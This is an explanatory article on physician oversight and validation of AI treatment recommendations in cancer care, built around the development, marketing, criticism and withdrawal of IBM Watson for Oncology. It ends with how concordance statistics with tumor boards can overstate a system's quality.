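# Physician oversight and clinical validation of AI recommendations in medicine, with the case of IBM Watson for Oncology

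## How doctors choose treatments, and what decision-support software adds

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. It ranges from drug-allergy alerts to programs that rank chemotherapy regimens, and it now includes chatbots that answer doctors' typed questions. Such software makes mistakes, so developers and hospitals test it before use, and doctors check its output during use. Both safeguards have been put to a difficult public test in cancer care, largely through IBM's Watson for Oncology, a treatment recommendation system trained by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

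### From diagnosis to treatment

Mrs. Dunn, an invented patient, is a 75-year-old retired piano teacher who has been coughing for two months. A scan shows a mass a little over four centimeters across in her right lung, and a tissue sample identifies it as adenocarcinoma, a common form of lung cancer. Her doctors then stage the cancer by working out how large the tumor is and how far it has spread. Stages run from I, a small tumor confined to where it began, to IV, cancer that has reached distant parts of the body. Further scans show that her cancer has spread to a lymph node inside the same lung but no farther, which makes it stage IIB. Doctors usually aim to cure stage II cancer, while at stage IV they more often aim to prolong life and relieve symptoms.

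Surgeons would normally operate at this stage, but Mrs. Dunn also has emphysema and could not breathe adequately after losing part of a lung. Her kidneys also work below normal capacity. Illnesses like these can be contraindications, features of the patient that make a treatment unsafe.

Her case goes to a tumor board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Tumor boards usually meet weekly, according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023). To decide well, the specialists need to know the tumor's stage, the patient's other illnesses and her performance status (a rating of how well she manages daily life). They often lack some of this information because pathology or radiology results are missing or referral forms are incomplete, and heavy caseloads cut discussion short. As a result,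 the quality of decisions varies. Much of the argument for decision-support software is based on these problems.

The board rules out surgery and chooses radiation and chemotherapy at the same time. It favors carboplatin with a second drug, paclitaxel, because carboplatin is gentler on the kidneys than cisplatin, a close chemical relative. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes nearly the same decision in a real case from Bangkok. A panel of cancer specialists at Bumrungrad International Hospital judged pairs of treatments without knowing which came from a doctor and which from Watson for Oncology. For a 75-year-old with stage IIB lung cancer, the panel accepted both cisplatin and carboplatin, each with paclitaxel, but preferred carboplatin because of the risk to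 the kidneys at that age. The panel rejected cisplatin with etoposide as too toxic for a patient of the same age and stage.

Paclitaxel can numb the fingers, and Mrs. Dunn still plays the piano every day. Pemetrexed is easier on the nerves, but the body clears it through the kidneys, and hers are weak. No trial can settle how much risk a pianist should accept to protect the feeling in her fingers. Her oncologist explains the trade-off and she chooses, perhaps against the board's first preference, and for reasons that may never appear in her record.

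If the cancer later returns in her liver, her doctors will also have to consider which treatments she has already had. Doctors call the first treatment a patient gets for advanced cancer first-line treatment. Second-line treatment follows when the first stops working or she can no longer tolerate it. A drug may have strong evidence as a first-line treatment but little as a third-line one. Doctors also consider cost alongside effectiveness. Suwanvecho and colleagues report that the panel preferred osimertinib to gefitinib for one stage IV lung cancer patient because it thought osimertinib more effective, and preferred alectinib to crizotinib for another because alectinib was more affordable.

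### What a guideline settles and what it leaves open

No oncologist can read everything published on every cancer, so expert bodies condense the research into clinical guidelines, which are published treatment advice for defined situations. In the United States, the main set for cancer comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centers. NCCN's *Development and Update of Guidelines* sets out the procedure. Each guideline has a panel of specialists from the member centers, with a patient advocate where possible. Each center and the advocate have one vote apiece. Panels revise each guideline at least once a year, after specialists at the centers have commented on the current version and staff have searched the literature. They also issue interim updates when important trial results or drug approvals arrive. Drug companies may request changes but may not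 pay for the work. Panel members may accept industry money, up to $20,000 from one company and $50,000 in total.

Each recommendation carries a category that combines two things, the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement on the panel.

| NCCN category | Evidence | Panel support for the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level: at least one randomized phase 3 trial (a large trial that assigns treatments by chance) or a robust pooled analysis | 85% or more |
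| 2A | Lower-level | 85% or more |
| 2B | Lower-level | 50% to just under 85% |
| 3 | Any level | Major disagreement |

Most recommendations fall in category 2A, which is also the default where the guideline gives no category. Much of standard cancer treatment therefore rests on smaller or weaker studies plus the agreement of specialists. For many situations nobody has run a large trial, and the weaker evidence limits what a guideline recommendation can prove about a treatment. The categories also affect insurance coverage. According to NCCN's *The Room Where It Happens* (2025), well over 85% of Americans have insurance plans that use the guidelines, and most of those plans cover categories 1 and 2A, while only some cover 2B.

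Panels also sort most drug treatments by preference. "Preferred" treatments have the best combination of efficacy, safety and evidence. "Other recommended" treatments may be somewhat less effective, more toxic, less well studied or much more expensive for a similar result. A third group is "useful in certain circumstances". NCCN counts all three groups as appropriate care and lists a range of options so that clinicians can fit the treatment to the patient. Panels write for most patients in a given situation and may leave out situations they expect in fewer than 5% of cases. The guideline can easily lack detail for a patient with Mrs. Dunn's combination of lung function, kidney function and hobby.

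The Bangkok study gives some idea of how often two different treatments are both acceptable. Of 313 pairs of treatments, 166 were identical. The panel accepted both treatments in 53 of the remaining 147 pairs, and had no preference in 21 of those 53. It rejected one or both treatments in the other 94 pairs. "Acceptable" meant in line with that hospital's own practice, and a panel elsewhere might have judged some treatments differently. Even so, the number of disagreements is a poor measure of errors, because over a third of them involved no unacceptable treatment.

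### Three ways to build the software

The oldest design uses hand-written rules. Doctors and programmers turn a guideline into a decision tree, a chain of questions in which each answer determines the next. Oehring and colleagues describe several such systems, including OncoDoc, which a Paris hospital helped to develop and first applied to breast cancer, and Oncoguide, whose Dutch developers converted the national guidelines for colorectal cancer into trees. For Mrs. Dunn, a doctor would enter the type and stage of cancer, whether surgery is possible, and her kidney function. The program would return the treatment at the end of that branch, along with the guideline passage behind it. The same entries always produce the same result, and a doctor can trace every step. But someone must revise the tree whenever the guideline changes, and it has no branch for a patient its writers did not foresee.

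A second design learns from labelled cases. Each case pairs a description of a patient with the treatment doctors marked as correct, and a statistical procedure adjusts the model until its output fits those labels. The model can then score treatments for new patients. Watson for Oncology mainly uses this design, although it also incorporates NCCN guidelines and searches the medical literature for supporting articles. Its input is a structured description of the patient. The breast cancer module has a repository of 270 attributes, including family history, earlier treatment and organ function. At the Bangkok hospital, nurses entered the data by hand and an oncologist checked it. The output is a ranked list in three colors, green for "recommended", yellow for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". A model of this kind can detect combinations of features that no one wrote down as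 a rule, but it also reproduces the good and bad habits of whoever labelled the cases. Some systems mix the two designs. For example, the British prototype Lung Cancer Assistant combines guideline rules with estimated probabilities.

A doctor using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can paste in Mrs. Dunn's whole referral letter, ask what to give her, and get several paragraphs of advice with reasons. The doctor doesn't have to fill in a form, and the model isn't limited to a fixed list of treatments. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and then tune them for particular uses. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* explains that the models generate replies from probabilistic patterns learned in training and keep track of earlier messages in the conversation. They can also produce false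 statements in fluent prose, an error known as hallucination, and may reinforce biases related to race, gender and disability. Many medical products try to limit hallucinations by retrieving passages from trusted publications and generating an answer from them. OpenEvidence, a widely used American service for clinicians, works this way, and its sources include the NCCN guidelines.

*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* reports that recent AI models have in many cases outperformed expert clinicians on standard assessments of clinical reasoning, but that there are still few applications in real care. These assessments provide the relevant facts in a written case, whereas Mrs. Dunn's doctors first had to find out about her kidneys and her piano.

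### Informing, recommending and acting

What the software is allowed to do matters as much as how it works. Some software only informs the doctor, by displaying the relevant guideline page or a graph of Mrs. Dunn's kidney tests, and the doctor draws the conclusion. Other software recommends a specific treatment for her. A third kind acts, changing a dose or sending an order without a doctor's approval.

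Real products blur these distinctions. An evidence summary that ends by favoring one regimen is effectively a recommendation. Some documentation tools listen to the consultation and suggest orders. Such a tool is making recommendations if a doctor has to approve each order, but it is much closer to acting on its own if the orders go through unless someone cancels them. The difference determines whether a doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient or can only discover it afterwards. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* cites studies in which clinicians were generally more comfortable with language models as assistants than as autonomous decision-makers.

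### How many doctors use it

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in early 2026. Of those who answered the question about AI use, 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% is higher because it adds the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Much of this use was paperwork. The most common single use, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

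Usage records point to heavier reliance on AI for clinical questions. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in *JAMA* of some 950,000 US clinicians on OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence and that the study measured use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or care improved.

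In rheumatology, the one specialty where a survey separates the two, far more doctors use general chatbots than purpose-built systems like Watson. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* reports a British Society for Rheumatology survey in which 66% of 173 respondents used language models and 2% used dedicated AI decision-support systems. The evidence on cancer doctors is thin. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of every oncologist in Luxembourg, which received 25 replies. All 25 respondents had used a language model for some purpose, and five had used one to support clinical decisions.

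### Testing before use, checking during use

Seventeen of those 25 oncologists named the lack of validated tools as a barrier, and 88% of the American physicians rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body as important to adopting AI. Validation means testing a system, before doctors rely on it, on patients like those it will serve. Physician oversight is review by a doctor who has the knowledge, time and authority to reject the software's recommendation. The two catch different mistakes. Suppose a program recommends cisplatin slightly too often for older patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time will probably never notice, because each recommendation looks defensible on its own, but a well-designed test on several hundred patients could expose the pattern. A program with an excellent test record may still recommend cisplatin to Mrs. Dunn because someone left her kidney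 results off the form, and only a person who knows her case will catch that mistake.

Oversight also depends on conditions that a busy clinic may not meet. A doctor may accept a machine's answer against better evidence, a tendency called automation bias, or may lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Doctors seek help where they know least, which is also where they are least able to recognize a bad answer. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the OpenEvidence data, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine.

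## Watson for Oncology: how it was built, sold and criticized

Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors hoped that Watson for Oncology would help colleagues treat cancers they seldom see. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers of the software, told STAT, an American medical news site, that his hospital wanted to share its experience with doctors who had not treated thousands of such patients themselves. STAT's investigation, published in September 2017, also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Much of what outsiders know about the product comes from that article and a second one that STAT published in July 2018.

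### From a quiz show to a cancer hospital

Watson began as a machine for playing quiz games. David Ferrucci, an IBM scientist, proposed it in 2006 to advance natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with written and spoken language. In 2011 it beat the champion Ken Jennings on the American television show *Jeopardy!* The next day IBM ran an advertisement about applying Watson to other fields, with health care first on the list.

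Some people at IBM had doubts, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021), which summarizes a New York Times article. Ferrucci, who left in 2012, warned colleagues that Watson identified patterns in words and predicted answers to questions, and that it was not ready for general commercial use. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled advising the company to start with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said.

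Kohn's proposal to predict whether a patient would react to a drug would have been much easier to test, because a hospital could count how often the predictions were right. A treatment recommendation for someone like Mrs. Dunn is harder to score, because she receives one treatment and nobody sees how she would have fared on another. IBM chose treatment recommendations, and in 2012 it agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering to train Watson for cancer care.

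### How the software produced a recommendation

For Mrs. Dunn, a nurse would first enter a description of her case. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 cases, lists the main items: general information, performance status, symptoms, stage, laboratory results, earlier treatment, imaging, spread of the cancer and pathology. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering such data and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". IBM said the software could also extract text from patient records, although a clinician had to verify the result.

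A model that doctors had trained on labelled cases then sorted the possible treatments into the three colors. According to the colorectal study, green meant strong evidence supported the treatment. Yellow (orange in STAT's description) meant a suitable alternative that an oncologist might choose on clinical judgment. Red meant that the patient had a contraindication or that there was strong evidence against the treatment. For drugs, the software added the dose, the likely side effects and ways to manage them. If it reached no clear result, it could suggest clinical trials suited to the patient.

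A separate search then attached journal articles and background information, some of which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected. According to the 2017 article in Scientific American, the attached articles did not influence the ranking. A doctor who saw a study next to a treatment marked green could easily assume that the study was the reason for the marking. One South Korean surgeon noticed that the attached study sometimes concerned patients with more advanced disease than his own patients had.

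Accounts differ on where the rankings came from. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review of July 2026, says the knowledge base came mainly from NCCN guidelines, together with the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering. STAT's reporters, who sat in on a training session, found that the recommendations depended entirely on what the hospital's doctors had taught the system. The two accounts may partly reflect different versions of the system, since IBM said in 2018 that it had added national guidelines during the previous year. Doctors trained at an American cancer center would also agree with NCCN guidelines much of the time, whether or not anyone had programmed those guidelines into the system.

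On either account, the model learned which treatments Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, without data on patient outcomes such as how long patients lived after each treatment. If the hospital's specialists favored drug A but similar patients lived longer on drug B, the model would still mark A green, and training it on more cases from the same specialists would only make it do so more consistently. Outcome data could expose that mistake, though not easily. Doctors tend to give gentler drugs to frailer patients, so a gentle drug can look ineffective merely because of who receives it.

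Seidman called the influence of his colleagues' preferences a "very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience with many patients is the next best thing to randomized trials. He said the hospital followed the available evidence and gave its own view only where there was none. His argument is strongest for a doctor with little cancer training, who would otherwise have to guess. It is weaker for second-line and third-line treatment, where experienced specialists at different hospitals often disagree and the software shows only one hospital's answer.

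### Training the model

STAT's reporters watched doctors and engineers start work on the software's recommendations for bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers met with a surgeon, a radiation specialist and an oncologist who specialized in drug treatment to decide what the software should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The options included removing the bladder and giving more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said bladder removal seldom cured such patients and had not lengthened their lives in his experience. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist. The doctors still had to assign a color to each treatment. Users in other countries would see the same green whether a treatment was supported by several large trials or only by the agreement of three doctors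 in a meeting.

The choice of training cases drew the most criticism. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that in 2014, during development, the team began with historical cases, the records of patients the hospital had already treated, but that IBM then decided synthetic cases would work better. A synthetic case is a hypothetical patient written by doctors or engineers. These were meant to represent groups of real patients at the hospital. The hospital explained the change in a statement for STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), which is reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

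The 2018 article draws on slides that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented to colleagues in June and July 2017. STAT saw only portions of the two presentations. According to the July slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each cancer. The slides gave the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. Norden wrote that the team had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

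Those are small numbers for the task. Seven yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 128 combinations, more than the number of cases in the ovarian set, and ten allow 1,024, more than the number in the lung set. The breast cancer module alone had 270 attributes. A model does not need an example of every combination, because it can generalize from similar patients. But it has few similar cases to learn from when a patient is unusual, such as a woman with both emphysema and weak kidneys, and doctors are most likely to want advice about such patients.

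The hospital said it used synthetic cases because standards of care were changing so fast that old records did not always reflect them, and because invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments than individual patients had received. The first reason has some merit. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said a single conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. A model trained on the previous five years of records would have learned the old treatment. But synthetic cases also go out of date unless doctors write new ones, and Kris admitted that updating the system had "been a struggle". The colorectal study reports updates every one to two months, while Norden's slides described the product as slow to adapt to new research and guidelines.

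Memorial Sloan Kettering's records may also have been too disorganized to give to Watson in bulk in 2014. In November 2017 the hospital hired Cota, a cancer data company, to help analyze its historical records, and received shares in Cota as part of the deal. Caitlin Hool, a hospital spokeswoman, said that disorganized data often made the information in medical records inaccessible.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the invented patients mattered. Some told STAT that hypothetical cases could train a system well if they resembled real patients. Jonathan Chen, who studies medical data at Stanford, wanted to see evidence that they did. Jana Eggers, head of the AI company Nara Logics, asked why anyone would make up patients when real ones were available. Nigam Shah, also at Stanford, was more concerned about whose opinions the cases reflected. He said customers thought they were getting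 the consensus of all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's experts, when they were getting the consensus of a small subset.

Shah's objection would apply equally to real cases if the same one or two doctors had labelled them. Synthetic cases have a further problem, because the people who choose the right treatment also invent the patients. They will tend to invent patients whose problems they recognize and whose test results are complete. Only a test on real patients can show how much this matters.

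STAT's two articles differ somewhat on how Watson was trained. The first reported that later sessions on bladder cancer would use real cases from the hospital, and three specialists attended the session its reporters saw. Practice may have varied between cancers. Regardless, no customer could have worked out from IBM's publicity how many doctors and patients a particular recommendation was based on.

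### Customers, prices and use

IBM began selling the product around 2014, when it had trained Watson on only a handful of cancers. Most of the business came from Asia. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok was the first hospital in the world to launch it, according to *AI and Healthcare*, an article by Kim, one of the hospital's managers. Suwanvecho and colleagues later ran their blinded comparison there. The Cancer Letter's *Manipal Hospitals to use IBM Watson technology* (2015) announced the first deployment in India and emphasized that Watson had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals. If STAT's account of the design is right, those pages supplied the supporting articles and had no effect on which treatment appeared in green.

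Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson for Oncology, depending on how many Watson products they bought, according to Deborah DiSanzo, then general manager of IBM Watson Health. A hospital that used it for 500 patients a year would have paid $100,000 to $500,000. Some customers also paid for consulting, and connecting the software to electronic medical records was expensive. At hospitals that didn't connect it, staff had to type in each patient's details.

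The software's value depended heavily on who else was available. When STAT's reporters visited Jupiter, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient that the oncologists had already identified. One of them, Sujal Shah, said the attached articles made him more confident in the choice, but he had learned nothing new from the software. At Manipal, S.P. Somashekhar said that for every case his tumor board discussed, there were five it had no time for, so an instant recommendation that usually matched the board's was valuable to him. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors in front of a screen showing Watson's output. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said this made it easier for junior doctors to question a senior colleague.

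UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad and whose company owned a majority of the Mongolian hospital. Chen thought patients benefited greatly, because generalists with little cancer training would otherwise have chosen their treatment. He may well be right, but he offered no data on patients' outcomes.

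Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A surgeon at Jupiter told patients that Watson gave them "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, believed that Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. Kim wrote that Watson searched thousands of patients' medical records. Doctors who believe any of this have good reason to defer to the software, but if they knew that one or two New York specialists wrote the training cases, they would probably treat its output as a colleague's opinion and feel freer to disagree.

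By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two of the hospitals that had adopted it were in the United States. Reports from the following summer often give a figure of 230 hospitals, but Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, which reproduces much of a reply by IBM's senior vice president John Kelly, shows that this number covered three cancer products. The other two were Watson for Genomics, which interpreted genetic tests, and Watson for Clinical Trial Matching. IBM's figure of 84,000 patients, given at the same time, also combined products.

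### MD Anderson's separate project

The best-known failure involving Watson in cancer care concerned a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which IBM and the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in October 2013. According to ITPro's *Big Data news* (2017), MD Anderson wanted it to analyze the existing records of patients with leukemia and lung cancer so that clinicians could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials.

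Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that acronyms, shorthand, human errors and different writing styles made medical records much harder for the software to read than anyone had expected. Watson also worked poorly with the hospital's newly updated record system, Advisory Board reports. Chin thought that even a working system would have had too few patients to learn from, because 10,000 lung cancer patients is not a large number once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to a drug.

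The University of Texas System audited the project's purchasing and put the total cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, quoting Forbes, lists the largest payments as $39.2 million to IBM and $21.2 million to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that MD Anderson bypassed the university system's purchasing rules. The auditors noted that the project changed focus several times, from one type of leukemia to another and then to lung cancer. MD Anderson's planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to Best Practice AI.

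MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016, and the audit became news the following February. IBM defended the Oncology Expert Advisor and told STAT that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology. People often miss this distinction and cite the $62 million as though it had paid for the system that hospitals in Asia were using. The audit is good evidence of poor purchasing and shifting plans at MD Anderson, but it provides very little evidence on whether Watson for Oncology gave sound advice.

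### Public claims and internal slides

STAT's first investigation presented Watson for Oncology as an immature product that IBM had oversold. Its reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, executives and AI experts, and found complaints abroad that the advice favored American practice. The second article made the more serious charge that IBM's managers had known about inaccurate recommendations while promoting the product. According to STAT, Norden's slides, which circulated widely among Watson Health's managers, described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" identified by IBM's own medical specialists and its customers. In one example, Watson recommended the cancer drug bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding.

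| Subject | IBM in public | Norden's slides, as STAT reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | IBM's website, February 2017: the product compares patients with "thousands of historical cases" | Synthetic cases, from 106 to 635 for each of eight cancers |
| Whose judgment | DiSanzo, 2017: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have" | One or two doctors trained the system for each cancer type |
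| Customers' opinion | DiSanzo, June 2017: "if I took it away now, I'd have a revolt" | A doctor at Jupiter: "We can't use it for most cases" |
| Quality of advice | Kelly, April 2018: the product is "going fabulously" | Recommendations "often inaccurate" |

IBM later said that DiSanzo's remark about bias referred to Watson in general, not to the cancer product. The comparison in the last row is also imperfect because Kelly spoke nine months after Norden's second presentation, and the software had changed by then.

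The contradiction over training data is harder to dismiss. In the spring of 2018, Kelly said at an IBM event that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". That July, the hospital itself confirmed and defended the use of synthetic cases. The conclusion that IBM misdescribed the training therefore does not depend on the slides or on STAT's selection from them. Kelly had also said that everyone involved needed to know what data had trained the system.

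The evidence on the quality of the advice is weaker. STAT had seen only parts of the presentations and published short quotations from them. From the phrase "multiple examples", readers can't tell whether unsafe recommendations appeared in one case in ten or one in a thousand. Norden was well placed to know and was writing for colleagues who could check his claims, but he was also arguing for changes. He wanted either more training cases, with a minimum set by statisticians, or recommendations based on standard guidelines, adapted to each country and with Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches marked as such. He also suggested that work with Cota could supply evidence from real patients. He left IBM for Cota in August 2017 and declined to discuss the slides with STAT.

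Norden's second proposal would have let a doctor see at a glance whether a treatment marked green reflected a national guideline or one hospital's practice. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal.

### How IBM and the hospital replied

IBM responded to STAT's 2017 investigation the same day with a web page called "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts". Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation* describes it as a collection of favorable comments from hospitals, former patients, doctors and researchers. IBM also told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before hospitals used it. This offered limited assurance, because doctors at the same hospital had trained it. In response to the complaints from abroad, IBM said that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice, drug supply and costs,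 and that it had assembled an international group of advisers.

*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018), published in *Fortune*, contains the fullest version of IBM's reply to the 2018 article. IBM said the article was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said the software now covered 13 cancers and that it had improved the software in response to customers' comments, new evidence and new treatments. It added that 11 releases in the past year had included national guidelines for cancers ranging from colon to liver. The point about timing is fair, since the slides were a year old and the additions addressed one of Norden's main criticisms. But IBM offered no alternative figures for the training cases and did not say how often the current version gave unsafe advice.

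Memorial Sloan Kettering's spokeswoman said that the critical documents reflected "the robust nature of the process" of building the product, and that the hospital was continually working with IBM to improve the product's accuracy and range. She said the treatment options were safe, but that no technology could replace a doctor who knew the patient, and that the tool was not equivalent to care at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The hospital also believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came from IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. Although internal criticism and testing errors are normal in software development, hospitals were already using this software to treat patients by 2017, and UB Songdo had no oncologist present to provide the judgment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's reply relied on.

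In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had halted or reduced their Watson cancer projects, and that the products had limited impact on patients, according to WRAL TechWire. DiSanzo had already published a reply to STAT, calling the picture in certain media reports incomplete and inaccurate. Kelly responded to the Journal in a blog post, which IBM introduced on its site as IBM's *Watson Health* (2018). He wrote that peer-reviewed research and user comments had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions. As examples, he said that the Department of Veterans Affairs had extended a contract that had so far supported nearly 3,000 veterans with stage IV cancer, and that researchers at the University of North Carolina had found new mutations that doctors could act on in 32% of patients. Both examples concerned Watson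 for Genomics, so they do not show whether Watson for Oncology recommended good treatments.

Neither STAT article identified a patient whom the software had harmed, and the second noted that the slides contained no mention of harm. Later reports went further than STAT had. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive credited STAT with the statement that no patients had died as a result of the advice. An IBM presentation about training methods is an unlikely place to find a record of harm. A patient who did badly on a poorly chosen treatment would look much like one whose cancer had progressed, and a hospital would have to compare outcomes across many patients to notice a difference.

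### Withdrawal and sale

IBM ended Watson for Oncology with little publicity, and the exact date is uncertain. Advisory Board reported in July 2021 that IBM had discontinued it. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*, which draws on the same New York Times article, says IBM ended both Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, a review published in February 2026, says the product ended because hospitals left and IBM sold its health division, after IBM had failed to show that the product was useful and safe. IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022, too late for the sale to be a cause if the 2020 date is right. Francisco Partners renamed the business Merative.

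## Agreement with doctors as a measure of quality

The studies that IBM cited in support of Watson for Oncology mostly measured how often the software and a hospital's doctors chose the same treatment. Researchers call this share concordance:

concordance = number of cases that match ÷ number of cases compared

Before calculating the rate of agreement, researchers have to decide what counts as a match and which cases to compare, and these choices can double the result. Suppose Watson had marked cisplatin with paclitaxel green for Mrs. Dunn and her board's choice, carboplatin with paclitaxel, yellow. Her case would be a disagreement if only green treatments counted as matches, but a match if yellow ones counted too. If Watson did not cover her type of cancer, researchers could count her case as a disagreement or leave it out.

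### One study, three results

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with the tumor board at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore on 638 breast cancers. The board had chosen treatments between 2014 and 2016, and Watson processed the same cases in 2016. The paper's summary gives a concordance of 93%.

In *Journal Review*, a critique he first posted on Twitter, Enrico Coiera (2018) pointed out that the paper contains two much lower figures for the same patients.

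| What counted as a match | Which decision by the board | Concordance | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | Original | 46% | 293 |
| Green or yellow | Original | 73% | 466 |
| Green or yellow | Original if it matched, otherwise a new decision in 2016 | 93% | 593 |

The difference between 46% and 73% comes from about 173 patients whose treatment Watson had marked yellow, "for consideration". Counting them as agreement is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often Watson rated the board's choice acceptable. But a reader who sees "93% agreement" will probably assume that the software and the doctors independently picked the same treatment. On the original decisions, that happened in fewer than half the cases.

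The rise in concordance from 73% to 93% is harder to defend. Somashekhar and colleagues had a sensible reason for a second review, because a board deciding in 2014 could not have chosen a drug that became available in 2015. In a blinded review in 2016, the board reconsidered the roughly 172 cases that had not matched, and about 127 of them (74%) now matched. The board did not reconsider the 466 cases that had matched the first time. As Coiera noted, this design meant concordance could stay the same or rise, but not fall. If the board had reviewed every case, concordance would have been about 86% if 10% of the original matches (about 47 patients) no longer matched, and about 78% if 20% no longer matched.

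The effect can be large. Two people tossing coins agree half the time. If one of them tosses once more whenever they disagree, their agreement rises to 75%, although neither has learned anything.

The Manipal board did not decide cases at random, and a second review may have turned only a few of its matches with Watson into disagreements. Where standards had not changed since 2014, the board's original decision was more likely to match Watson's, so the cases most in need of a second look were concentrated among the disagreements. The published figures don't show how many matches would have changed. The board could have estimated this by reviewing a random sample of the matches along with the disagreements.

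IBM drew a bolder conclusion from the study. Andrew Norden, the IBM Watson Health executive whose internal slides later reached STAT, wrote about it in the company's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* when Somashekhar presented it at a conference in December 2016. In the figures reported at the time, concordance rose from 73% to 90% after the second review, which Norden wrote showed that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". Concordance was only 45% for metastatic breast cancer, but Norden wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had often overridden well-founded recommendations because of a patient's particular circumstances. That may be true of many of those patients. But no result could have counted against Watson if agreement is taken to show that the software is good and disagreement is put down to unusual patients.

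### Agreement by chance

Some matches would occur even if the software ignored the patient. Suppose 70% of the patients at a clinic receive the same regimen. A program that recommended that regimen to everyone would have a concordance of 70%. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the program that always recommends the same regimen, observed and expected agreement are both 70%, so its kappa is 0.

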